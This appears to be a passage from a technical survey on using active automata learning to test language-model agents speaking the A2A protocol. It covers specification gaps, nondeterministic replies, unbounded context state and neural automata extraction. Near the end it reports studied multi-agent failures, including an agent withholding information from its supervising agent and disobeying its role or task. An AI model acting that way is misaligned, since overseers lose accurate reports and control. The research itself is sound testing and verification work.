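In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used the text of the A2A 1.0 specification to build a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. It has more than nine states because it covers a whole interaction, from finding an agent and logging in to the end of a task.

They used language models for most of the extraction. The models turned the specification into 929 short formal statements, 283 of which described states or transitions. The system built a separate machine for each of six stages, such as authentication and interruption, then joined the machines and removed duplicates. People checked the results between the main steps. One complete run cost about $41 in model fees.

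Lotfi and colleagues then used the models to search the machine for missing protections. They assumed that every party follows all requirements and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard, so any remaining problem is a fault in the specification that even a perfect implementation would have.

Five searches produced 17 different candidates. An automated check removed one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the problem. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. They also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real problems found. At that precision, an F1 score of 84.6% requires a recall of 100%. That recall can cover only the candidates under review, because nobody has a complete list of the problems in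 A2A.

Many of the 11 findings concern identity and trust. The specification does not bind a conversation's context identifier to the client that started it or require an agent to prove the skills it claims, and a chain of agents can lose track of who made the original request. For three findings, the researchers also built models that a program could check. Each model had the problem under A2A's existing protections but not after the researchers added the proposed remedy.

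Three other findings are closer to unhandled states:

- **No time limit on interruptions.** A task can stay in input-required or auth-required for ever if nobody responds.
- **Circular delegation.** An agent that needs authorisation may pass the request back to its own client, which may be another agent waiting for authorisation. If the chain forms a loop, every agent in it can end up waiting for another. This is a deadlock in Brand and Zafiropulo's sense if no messages remain in transit.
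- **Concurrent access.** Conditions that a server has checked for one request can change before the server acts on it, because another request arrives in between.

A learner that tests one agent with one request at a time would have trouble finding the deadlock, which needs several agents, or the concurrency problem, which needs overlapping requests. It could observe that a task stays in input-required, but no finite wait would prove that the task has no time limit.

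Lotfi and colleagues tested their extraction method on 14 older protocols with known state machines. It recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, with another language model judging whether differently worded labels meant the same thing. It produced 804 transitions in total, compared with the 297 in the known machines. Lotfi and colleagues explain that specifications describe many actions that the reference diagrams leave out, so some of the extra transitions may be correct. The extracted A2A machine could still easily lack some transitions, and the search would not find a problem that depends on one of them.

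The state machine seemed to help find problems. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without a state machine and asked it to find problems, it produced nine candidates in two runs. All nine failed the later checks, mostly because existing rules prevented the suspected problems. That model dates from early 2026, and current models might do better.

### Machines from a text and machines from a system

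The extracted machine describes behaviour that the specification permits, while a learned machine describes what one server did in the learner's tests, so the two can differ even if neither contains a mistake.

A specification often allows several outcomes for the same input, such as an ordinary message or a new task in reply to a first request. A state machine extracted from the specification can include both outcomes, while a learned Mealy machine contains only the one the server produces. A tester comparing the two machines should therefore check that the specification permits the learned behaviour, rather than expect the machines to be identical.

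A state in a specification also means something different from a state in a learned machine. A specification lists its states by name, but a learner separates two states only if some input sequence produces different outputs. An agent responds to new messages, cancellations and subscriptions in the same way whether a task has completed or failed. If the alphabet contained only those three operations and the output included nothing else about the task, the learner would merge the two states. It would need an operation such as Get Task to distinguish them.

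Conversely, one official status can correspond to several learned states. An agent might ask first for a travel date and then for a passport number, with the task in input-required both times. A date answers only the first question, so a learner whose alphabet distinguished dates from passport numbers could find two states where the specification has one.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that methods such as fuzzing can test conformance but cannot reveal specification gaps that all compliant implementations inherit. This is true of faults that look the same in every implementation, but a gap can become visible when developers fill it differently, as with the pings in QUIC. The different next statuses in a2akit and ADK-Rust show that A2A has such gaps too.

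Testing implementations can also find errors that reading the specification would not reveal. For example, A2A has a status for failed tasks, but the Python library apparently did not always save it.

### Conformance kits and active learning

The A2A project's Technology Compatibility Kit checks whether a server meets requirements in the specification. The project also has an integration test kit for its programming libraries. According to the project's release notes, a change in May 2026 set up tests of resubscribing, in which a client reconnects to the updates for a task. MCP has a similar conformance suite that runs prepared scenarios against clients and servers.

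Such kits are useful for checking written rules. For example, a test can finish a task, send it another message and check for UnsupportedOperationError. But the sequences are fixed in advance, so a server can pass every test and still have a fault, like the one in the open/send machine, that appears after a different sequence. A learner generates new sequences from the replies it has already received, so it could reach a fault that nobody anticipated.

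There is little published evidence on active learning for these protocols. As of September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues had not tested any A2A implementations and listed fuzzing of A2A's message flows as future work. Their review of earlier research includes protocol state fuzzing of TLS and DTLS but no comparable study of A2A, though it could have missed one, particularly in a field this new.

A2A's protocol layer suits a learner because it has a short list of operations and named errors, and because starting a new task in a new context is a simple way to reset the agent, provided that the agent keeps nothing from earlier conversations. The main difficulty is that the agent chooses whether to open a task, ask a question or reject the request. If a language model makes that choice, the same first message can lead to the input-required state in one run and the completed state in the next.

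## When the same messages get different replies

L* enters each reply in its table once and never revises it, which is safe only if replies are deterministic. An agent that completes a request in one run but responds to the same request with a question in the next breaks that assumption, and a single unusual reply can make the learned machine wrong.

### One false cell

In the first table for the open/send service, the row for "send" was ok, error, the same as the row for the initial state. To fill the first of those two cells, the learner resets the service and sends "send, open", which should return error, ok. Suppose that just this once the service is overloaded and returns error, error. The row for "send" is then error, error, which matches no upper row. L* moves "send" to the upper part, sends its usual further queries and builds this hypothesis:

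| State | open | send |
|---|---|---|
| A | ok, go to B | error, go to C |
| B | error, stay in B | ack, stay in B |
| C | error, go to B | error, go to A |

State C does not exist, but it looks like a real fault in which the service, after a failed "send", answers "open" with an error and opens the session anyway. The proofs that L* never adds nonexistent states apply only if the same messages always get the same replies.

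A conformance test that sent "send, open" again would receive "error, ok" and report a counterexample. L* responds to a counterexample by adding rows or columns, which doesn't change the false cell. The next hypothesis would make the same wrong prediction, and the test would find the same counterexample again. A false cell can also make the rows of two different states equal, so that the learner merges them.

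With an agent, unusual replies could be much more common than in this example. Suppose each abstract reply is the usual one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that a ten-step query gives its usual trace (the whole sequence of replies) is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

and the probability that two runs both do so is $0.60^2 \approx 0.36$. For a target with 10 states and 12 inputs, L# may need up to 1,486 queries. If each had ten steps, the learner would have a 95% chance of getting only usual traces if no more than about one reply in 290,000 was unusual.

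Independence is also a generous assumption for an agent, because an unusual reply stays in the context and can affect later ones.

### Where the differences come from

Sampling is the most obvious reason replies differ. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice of each token favours the most probable ones. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which should make replies repeatable.

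Language models often give different replies to the same message, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen models 1,000 times at that setting. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave "New York City".

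The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Traffic from other users can therefore slightly change the probabilities that the model computes. If two tokens are almost tied, this is enough to change which one is more probable.

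Both birthplaces in the experiment are correct, so a mapper that recorded only the rough meaning would probably map them to the same abstract output. The problem is more serious when the near-tie occurs at a token that determines the agent's next action, such as whether it calls a tool or asks the client a question.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant low-level programs so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with an improved version. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the approach that same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). However, a tester cannot turn this on in another company's server.

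Timing can also change a reply even when the model produces the same text, as happens with Get Task or when a mapper's timeout is too short.

Replies can also differ because the target has changed. An agent that checks a supplier's stock may complete an order in the morning and reject the same order in the afternoon because the part is out of stock. The company that hosts the model may also replace it without telling anyone. Sampling gives each reply a roughly stable probability, which a tester can estimate by repeating the query. After an unannounced update, however, averaging replies from the old and new versions gives an estimate that matches neither.

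### Removing the variation

The simplest remedy is to repeat each query and give the learner the most common result. Ferreira, Henry and colleagues tested a typical version in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (2023). Their program ran each query at least 5, 10 or 20 times and accepted a result once 80% of the runs agreed. Otherwise, it kept repeating the query, up to a limit of 10, 20 or 30 runs, and then took the majority result.

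Majority voting treats every departure from the usual reply as noise. If the runs are independent and the usual trace has a probability above one half, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of runs. But the usual trace becomes less likely as queries get longer. If each reply has a 0.95 probability of being the usual one, the probability of the whole trace drops below one half at 14 steps. Even for the ten-step query, five runs reach 80% agreement only about a third of the time.

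A tester could vote on each reply separately, which would need fewer runs. This works if the noise affects only what the learner sees, as when a network corrupts a reply on its way back, but it does not work well if the agent itself did something different, because the later replies then belong to a different conversation.

Repeating each test also multiplies the time conformance testing takes. In the earlier 10-state example, the W-method could take 79 minutes to cover one extra state. With 20 runs of each test, that becomes about 26 hours.

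Ferreira and colleagues developed a method that accepts some wrong replies and corrects them later. They define a conflict as a reply that contradicts an earlier one, so that no single machine of the kind being learned could produce both. In the open/send example, the reply to the longer query "send, open, open" begins with "error, ok", which conflicts with the false reply to "send, open". L* sends both queries but does not compare the replies.

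Their system puts a component called the reviser between the learner and the target. The reviser stores all current observations in a tree and answers the learner's queries from it, contacting the target only when the tree has no answer. When a conflict appears, the reviser corrects the tree and restarts the learner. The learner can then rebuild its table from the stored replies without repeating those queries on the target.

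The reviser needs a rule for choosing between conflicting replies. It can keep the most frequent reply, which suits random noise, or the most recent one, which suits a target that has changed, such as after an unannounced model update. Similarly, the final machine can be the latest hypothesis or the one that came up most often during learning.

The experiments used 36 Mealy machines from earlier studies, with 4 to 66 states, and added random errors to the inputs or outputs. The conflict-aware method found the correct machine in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for ordinary learners with majority voting. Much of the improvement came from needing fewer repeats. Newer algorithms such as L# lost their advantage over L* in these experiments, apparently because luck in the search for counterexamples mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

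It is unclear how much noise the method can handle, because the paper describes the error rates as probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 per symbol but labels the results 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.1%. If the percentages are right, even the highest rate is one-fiftieth of the 5% in the ten-step example. Ferreira and colleagues also left tests on real changing targets for future work. Their proofs show that the reviser handles conflicts consistently, but not that the final machine is correct.

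Repeating a query cannot correct an error that occurs every time. *CEDAR* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting, where a language model answers the learner's queries about how to carry out an instruction. The system reconciles inconsistent answers in its store of past queries. To find systematic errors, it carries out the learned plan and treats a failure as a counterexample. The unreliable language model in that system is the teacher, but when an agent is the target, its varying replies may be what the tester wants to learn.

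### Modelling the variation

An observably non-deterministic machine allows several outputs for the same input in the same state. The state, the input and the output together must determine the next state:

$$\delta : Q \times I \times O \to Q$$

The function is defined only for outputs that can occur. For example, a request might lead to one state if the agent replies "completed" and to another if it replies "input-required". The learner keeps both replies as part of the agent's behaviour.

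In *Automata Learning for Security Testing and Analysis in Networked Environments*, Pferscher (2023) developed a learner that builds simplified models of this kind. It was needed because implementations of communication protocols did not always behave deterministically, which caused problems when learning them in practice.

These machines record which replies can occur but not how often. The learner has to repeat each query until it can reasonably assume it has seen every possible reply, and no finite number of runs can guarantee this for a black box. The output also has to show which state the agent moved to. For example, an agent might report "completed" in two runs but book the flight in only one. If the mapper passes on only the status, the same state, input and output lead to two different states, which this kind of machine can't represent.

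A Markov decision process (MDP) adds the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and input. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) uses a faulty coffee machine as an example. After a coin and a button press, the machine delivers coffee with probability 0.8 and resets with probability 0.2. The paper's method learns MDPs in which the output always identifies the next state, as in an observably non-deterministic machine.

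Their version of L* fills each cell of the table with counts of the outputs seen so far. Two rows no longer have to be identical to represent the same state, but their counts must not differ by more than chance could explain. Suppose an output appeared in a share $p_1$ of the $n_1$ runs for one cell and in a share $p_2$ of the $n_2$ runs for another. The learner treats the cells as different if

$$|p_1-p_2| > \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$$

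where $\alpha$ sets how strong the evidence has to be. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the value in their experiments, telling an observed rate of 3% from one of 10% takes about 1,500 runs for each cell. Telling 3% from 6% takes about 8,200.

The learner also treats two cells as different if an output has appeared in one but never in the other. This can separate rows that belong together. Suppose two histories lead to the same state, where the agent asks a question in 3% of runs. With 50 runs of each history, there is a 34% chance that the question appears after only one of them. Requiring a minimum number of runs before any comparison reduces this risk. Until a transition reaches that minimum, the learner sends it to a state called "chaos", which shows where the model is incomplete.

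Tappler and colleagues proved that the learned model converges to the correct MDP as the number of runs grows without limit. They give no guarantee for a finite number, and their experiments needed many runs even for small systems:

| Target | True states | Learned states | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a small grid | 35 | 35 | 391,530 |
| Robot on a larger grid | 72 | 72 | 515,950 |
| Slot machine | 109 | 109 | 7,542,332 |
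| Randomised agreement protocol | 272 | 163 | 98,064 |

If each run took one second, learning the small grid would take four and a half days and learning the slot machine would take 87 days. The slot machine's 109 states had already appeared in an experiment with about 1.6 million runs, but the probabilities were less accurate.

In the agreement protocol, two processes use random coin flips to settle on a common value. With the least favourable order of steps, the chance that one particular process ends on heads and the other on tails is 10.7%. The learned model gave this outcome a probability of zero. Tappler and colleagues explain that the learner never reached many of the states because they were very unlikely to be reached within a limited number of steps. A tester looking for faults would need to know that the two processes can finish without agreeing, but would conclude from this model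 that they cannot.

Testers can also fit a Markov chain, a simpler probabilistic model, to recordings of agents at work, as Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues (2026) do in *ATLAS*.

The problem is much easier if only the timing varies. Dengler and colleagues assume that the target's replies are deterministic and model its random delays as part of its behaviour. Their method first learns an ordinary Mealy machine, then plans routes through it that use each transition at least $k$ times, with as few extra steps as possible. Repeating every L* query $k$ times would be wasteful because each query starts from the initial state, so the learner would measure the transitions near that state far more often than necessary.

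The accuracy depends on $k$. Let $F(t)$ be the true probability that a reply arrives within time $t$, and $\hat F_k(t)$ the share of $k$ measured replies that did. A standard result bounds the largest error:

$$\Pr\left(\sup_t |\hat F_k(t)-F(t)|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$$

With $k = 1{,}000$, as in their experiments, the error is at most about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

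A test on a PostgreSQL database measured how long it took to combine four tables in different orders. A model that ignored the order gave a mean delay of 191 milliseconds. A model that took the last step into account gave means from 47 to 432 milliseconds, depending on which table came last. The same approach could show that an agent takes longer after certain messages, but it cannot represent an agent that sometimes asks a question instead of answering.

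### A question in 3% of runs

An agent might complete a certain booking request in 97% of runs and ask a clarifying question in the other 3%. If the client's developers never saw the question during testing and wrote no code for it, the client would do nothing when it arrived. The task can then stay in the input-required state forever, because A2A sets no time limit. A service that handled 10,000 of these booking requests a day would leave about 300 of them waiting.

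Majority voting would almost certainly discard the question, because the chance that it appears in more than half of 20 runs is about two in a trillion. More runs would make that chance even smaller. Conflict-aware learning with the most-frequent rule would also discard the question. With the most-recent rule, the question could enter the tree, but the next ordinary reply would replace it.

Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem either, because it can hide replies that the deployed agent gives. A tester who ran the agent at temperature zero, with a fixed order of floating-point additions, might get repeatable replies and learn a Mealy machine from them. That machine would contain only what the agent does when it always takes the most probable token. If the deployed agent used sampling, it could still ask its question in 3% of runs.

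An observably non-deterministic machine or an MDP can keep the question, but only if the learner sees it. The chance of missing it in 50 independent runs is

$$0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$$

The tester needs 99 runs to bring this below 5%. A tester can add a branch to an observably non-deterministic machine after seeing it once, but needs many more sightings to estimate its probability for an MDP. For finding unhandled states alone, the observably non-deterministic machine may be the better choice, because a tester can investigate a missing response without knowing exactly how often it is needed.

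The fault may lie in what happens after the question, so the learner also has to test inputs from that point. It cannot make the agent ask the question, which has only a 3% chance of appearing in a run, so trying each of 12 inputs 50 times after it would take about 20,000 runs. If the fault also required a second event with a 3% chance, the two would occur together in about one run in 1,100, and the learner would need about 3,300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing them together at least once.

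Models that keep rare replies also record chance failures. If the connection to the agent failed in 3% of runs, the counts would look the same as for the question, although the failure might have nothing to do with the agent. A mapper can separate these two cases by giving a lost connection and a request for clarification different names, but it cannot separate causes that produce the same reply. A question that appears once in 50 runs might come from sampling, a briefly unavailable tool or a model update halfway through the experiment, and the learner would receive "input-required" in all three cases.

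## When the state is held in natural-language context

Even an agent that always gives the same replies to the same messages can have too many states to learn. L* needs a target with a finite, preferably small, number of states, a fixed alphabet and a reliable reset. A network server's state consists of variables that programmers chose, whereas an agent's state is mostly text. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) defines an agent's state as the trace of its conversation.

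### Finitely many states in principle

The argument that such an agent is a finite state machine has five premises:

1. The model's weights stay fixed, so the probabilities of the next token depend only on the context.
2. The vocabulary contains a finite number of tokens, $T$.
3. The context holds at most $K$ tokens.
4. Decoding is fixed, so the same context always produces the same next token.
5. The agent stores nothing outside the context.

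A finite vocabulary and a bounded context allow only finitely many contexts, and each leads to exactly one reply because the weights and decoding are fixed. The agent is therefore a Mealy machine whose state is its context while it waits for a message. The next message is the input, and the reply is the output. The agent adds the message to its context, generates the reply and waits again in its next state. If a message doesn't fit, the surrounding program cuts old text or returns an error, and the next state is still determined as long as the program always follows the same rule.

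The number of states stays finite even with sampling. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat each token as one step and every possible context as a state. The model's probabilities then define a Markov chain, and once the context is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. Their small example, with two tokens (0 and 1) and a context of three tokens, has 14 states, made up of two sequences of one token, four of two and eight of three. They gave the trained model each of these sequences and read off all of its transition probabilities.

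For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, the same count gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} T^i \approx T^K = (10^5)^{100{,}000} = 10^{500{,}000}$$

A learner that sent a billion queries a second for a billion years would send about $3 \times 10^{25}$. Most of the contexts in the count are gibberish that no conversation would produce, but removing them still leaves far too many to query. Zekri and colleagues estimate that even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had about $10^{9632}$ possible transitions, while its training text contained only about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens.

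The fifth premise is also false for many agents, because they keep notes, files or database records. The argument still works if this storage has a fixed limit, but the number of states becomes even larger.

### Which differences count

A system with many internal states can still be learnable. A server with one gigabyte of memory has about $10^{2{,}400{,}000{,}000}$ possible memory contents, yet de Ruiter and Poll learned models of TLS servers with 6 to 16 states, because the learner separates states only when their later replies differ. The same argument could apply to an agent, since most differences between contexts should disappear if the mapper reports only the status of an A2A task.

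A criterion named after the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode makes it possible to check this. Two histories $u$ and $v$ are equivalent if every continuation $w$ produces the same outputs after both:

$$u \sim v \iff \lambda(\delta(q_0,u),w) = \lambda(\delta(q_0,v),w) \;\text{ for every } w$$

Equivalent histories form a group, and the minimal machine has exactly one state for each group. If there are infinitely many groups, no finite machine can reproduce the behaviour.

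Suppose a garage's agent asks a supplier's agent for brake pads. The supplier asks whether they are for the front or rear wheels, so the task's status is input-required. In one conversation, the garage answers that they are for the front. In another, it gives the same answer but adds that they must not cost more than €50. The supplier then asks for a delivery address in both conversations, so the status is input-required again and the two status sequences are identical so far. The garage sends the same address in both. In the first conversation, the task moves to completed, with pads that cost €80. In the second, the supplier asks whether the garage will accept a price of €80, and the task stays in input-required.

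The address distinguishes the two histories, so they belong to different groups. A correct machine needs two states where A2A has one status, even though the observer records only statuses.

The number of groups can grow quickly. For example, an agent might let a client add any of 20 parts to an order, remove a part, or ask whether a part is in the order, while the mapper reports only "ok", "yes" or "no". Any two orders differ in at least one part, and asking about that part distinguishes them. The minimal machine therefore has one state for each possible set of parts, or $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 states. With 60 inputs, the bound for L# is about 67 trillion queries.

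Ordinary shopping-basket software has just as many states, but a tester can limit the alphabet to one or two parts because the code probably treats all parts alike. That assumption is riskier for a language model, which might confuse two parts with similar names but handle the rest correctly.

The argument about abstract outputs therefore holds for some agents. An agent that translates each message independently could have a single state if the mapper reports only that a translation arrived. But a negotiating agent's later statuses can depend on almost anything in the conversation, and coarser outputs do not remove that dependence.

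### Differences that appear late

Two histories can also look identical for many messages before they diverge. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column still has room, so two different boards allow the same next moves as long as neither has a full column. For one pair of boards, the shortest sequence that distinguishes them has four moves, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish them. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

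Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost every next turn the networks proposed was legal. Two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, but the networks often treated them differently. Even the network that did best on this test failed it about half the time. Another network produced valid routes 99% of the time, but only 69% of the time when random detours replaced 1% of its turns, and 8% when they replaced 10%.

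The study also included language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated two sets of statements alike when both allowed the same arrangements. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are weak evidence about them. The test is still useful because it shows how an agent can sort histories into more groups than its task requires. For example, a supplier's agent might react differently to the same order depending on which part the client mentioned first, and a learner that found this extra state would have found a possible fault.

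### Messages with unlimited content

A TLS mapper can turn "Finished" into a real message because the specification defines every field. Zheng and Zhang point out in *AgentRFC* (2026) that messages between agents also contain instructions and results in ordinary language, which a model interprets at runtime. A client can word a cancellation request in unlimited ways, and some wordings change what it is asking for.

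Several messages can safely share one abstract name only if, in every state, the agent gives them the same abstract reply and moves to equivalent states. "Please cancel the order" and "Please cancel the order unless it has already shipped" do not meet this condition, although a tester could easily call both *cancel*.

If the mapper switches between the two sentences, the learner will get different replies to the same abstract input and cannot distinguish this from random variation due to sampling. Always sending the same sentence avoids the problem, but the learned machine then describes only how the agent behaves when sent that sentence. In the brake-pad example, a mapper whose "answer" input never mentioned a price limit would never put the agent in the second state.

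A tester can add more inputs, but doubling the alphabet from 12 inputs to 24 nearly quadruples the W-method's bound on the number of tests if the tester allows for one extra state. The tester also has to guess which differences in wording matter to the agent, whereas a TLS tester can get much of that information from the specification.

### Resets that do not reset

A new A2A task starts from a clean state only if the mapper also gives it a new context identifier. Otherwise, each query continues from the previous one. Even a new identifier does not reset an agent that keeps notes about each client.

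Suppose the supplier's agent stores the garage's €50 limit. The next query starts a new task and doesn't mention a limit, but the agent asks about the price instead of completing the order. Its reply depends on which queries the learner happened to send before.

Repeating a query helps with random variation, but not with state that carries over between runs. Suppose a query ends by setting a limit, and a tester runs it 50 times. The first run tests the agent without a stored limit and the other 49 test it with one, so a majority vote would choose the wrong reply 49 to 1. The formulas for how many repetitions a tester needs no longer apply, because the runs are not independent.

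Protocols may not offer a command to reset the other side's state. Zheng and Zhang found incomplete session state machines in all four agent protocols they compared. At the time, MCP created sessions implicitly and had no explicit way to close, revoke or suspend them. MCP has since dropped sessions, but its tools can still keep data. Learning methods that work without a reset generally need a target that can return to its earlier states, which an agent that only adds to its notes may never do.

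### Automata from neural networks

Researchers have used L* to learn automata from neural networks, under much easier conditions than a deployed agent offers. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) applied it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, update a list of numbers after each symbol, and accept or reject the sequence at the end. They answered each membership query by running the network on the sequence.

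To answer equivalence queries, they looked inside the network. Their program divided the possible lists of numbers into regions and treated each region as a state, which gave a second automaton to compare with the learner's hypothesis. When the two automata disagreed about a sequence, the program ran the network on it to see which was right. If the hypothesis was wrong, the sequence became a counterexample. Otherwise, the program split one of the regions. Agreement between the two automata did not prove that either matched the network.

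The method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states. It also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

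On the same network, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after 178 seconds, but its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. The next refinement did not finish within the time limit. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton. The automata grew differently for networks trained to recognise balanced brackets. Each counterexample led to an automaton that could handle one more level of nesting, but no finite automaton can handle every level. An agent that tracks subtasks inside other subtasks could cause the same problem.

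Transformers lack the step-by-step state of a recurrent network because they can access all earlier symbols directly. The method in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore simulates the transformer as a machine with continuous states before extracting a finite one. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) instead used the numbers that the transformer computes just before its output. They extracted Moore machines, whose outputs depend only on the current state.

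Their transformers had one layer and were trained on sequences of 32 symbols. For six of the seven languages, the method recovered the intended machine in 17 of 18 runs. The exception was parity, which requires telling whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The transformers did not learn to do this for long sequences, and Adriaensen and Maene explain that extraction inevitably fails when a network does not generalise.

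Even when extraction succeeds, a tester who looks only at the extracted machine can miss the network's errors. For brackets nested at most two deep, the method found the intended machine every time. But on test sequences of 100 symbols, the transformers matched that machine for only about 45 positions on average before their first error.

Later work has not settled whether such results apply to language models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a way to extract short, readable programs from transformers that have each learned one synthetic task. The paper leaves open whether language models, which learn many tasks at once, contain similar programs. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) shows that results about transformers that accept or reject sequences do not always hold for transformers that generate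 text, as language models do.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, do address generated text. A weighted automaton puts a number on each transition and uses these numbers to assign a value, such as a probability, to every sequence. Their method fills a table like the one in L*, but each cell holds the network's numerical output for prefix $p$ followed by suffix $s$:

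$$H[p,s] = f(ps)$$

The number of states equals the rank of the full table, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be built by adding and scaling the others. If the true rank is too high, the method keeps only the most important part, which introduces some error.

The difficulty is the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prefixes and suffixes of at most two tokens, the table has about $10^{10}$ rows and $10^{10}$ columns, or $10^{20}$ cells. The reduction also covers only one-layer transformers, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tried it on real models. They argue that any method for capturing a transformer's full distribution over a realistic vocabulary must face a similar trade-off. Their argument does not rule out smaller models of an agent for a tester who needs only a few abstract outputs rather than the full distribution.

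### Numbers and identifiers

Some messages can take infinitely many values but are still easy to describe. A price can be any number, but an agent's response might depend only on whether it is above or below €500. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) presents a way to learn machines whose transitions carry conditions such as "below 500" instead of single inputs. There can be infinitely many inputs, but the states and outputs remain finite.

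Their learner first builds an ordinary Mealy machine from a few sample values, then generalises each value to a condition. Suppose an agent completes orders below €500 and asks for authorisation for orders of €500 or more. The learner might try €100 and €1,000 and place the boundary at €1,000. A counterexample of €700 would show that the boundary is lower, and further counterexamples would move it to €500. The proof that learning ends assumes that the learner can infer the conditions from finitely many examples, as it can with intervals or equality with particular values. It also assumes a teacher that can answer equivalence queries.

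A symbolic automaton checks each value only when it arrives, so it cannot store an arbitrary price limit and compare it with a later price. Register automata can store a fixed number of values from earlier messages, usually to check whether a later value equals one of them. They suit identifiers well. For example, a register automaton can describe a tool that accepts a payment only if its handle matches that of the basket opened earlier, without a separate state for every possible handle. Some extended versions can also check whether one stored number is larger than another, which would cover the €50 limit.

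Free text goes beyond both. Numbers have an order, so a learner can locate a boundary between them and infer a lot about the values in between from a few examples. Sentences have no comparable order: adding "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewording may leave its meaning unchanged. One could define a condition such as "the agent understands this message as a cancellation", but checking it would require running the agent, and a few examples would not show where the condition stops being true.

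Text can also change how the agent reads later messages. A client might write that "the usual" means front brake pads, or that silence for a day counts as approval. To represent this, a register would have to hold a rule rather than a value, and the automaton would have to apply that rule to new text. A mapper could extract a few fields, such as the price and the part number, and pass only those to the learner, but the learned machine would then miss any behaviour that depended on the rest of the message.

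### Which failures depend on meaning

How much a model of message order could reveal depends partly on how agents fail. Cemri and colleagues studied seven frameworks in which language-model agents work together, and found 14 kinds of failure. Human experts developed the categories, and a language model then labelled a larger set of recorded runs. The percentages below come from the study's October 2025 version. They add up to about 100, so they are shares of all recorded failures rather than of all runs. The table groups the failures differently from the study, by whether they mainly concern the order and ending of the exchange or its meaning.

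| Mainly concerns | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Order or ending | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| Order or ending | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Order or ending | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| Order or ending | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Both | Losing part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| Meaning | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Meaning | Disobeying the task description | 11.8% |
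| Meaning | Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Meaning | Not checking the result, or only partly | 8.2% |
| Meaning | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Meaning | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Meaning | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Meaning | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Meaning | Withholding information | 0.85% |

By this grouping, about 37% of the failures concern order or ending and about 61% concern meaning. The first figure probably overstates what a learner that records only message types and statuses could detect. It could detect that an agent repeated a step, but not whether the repetition was unnecessary. A task that ends too early has the same "completed" status as one that ends on time. However, a missing check could be visible in the order of messages if checking has its own message type.

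Statuses may not be enough to reveal that an agent has withheld information. In one of the study's examples, an agent learned from documentation that a login required a phone number as the username. It did not tell the supervising agent, which had supplied an email address, and the login failed. This could happen even if every message were well formed and arrived in a permitted state. Cemri and colleagues argue that standard message formats do not fix this kind of misalignment, because it also occurs between agents within a single framework.

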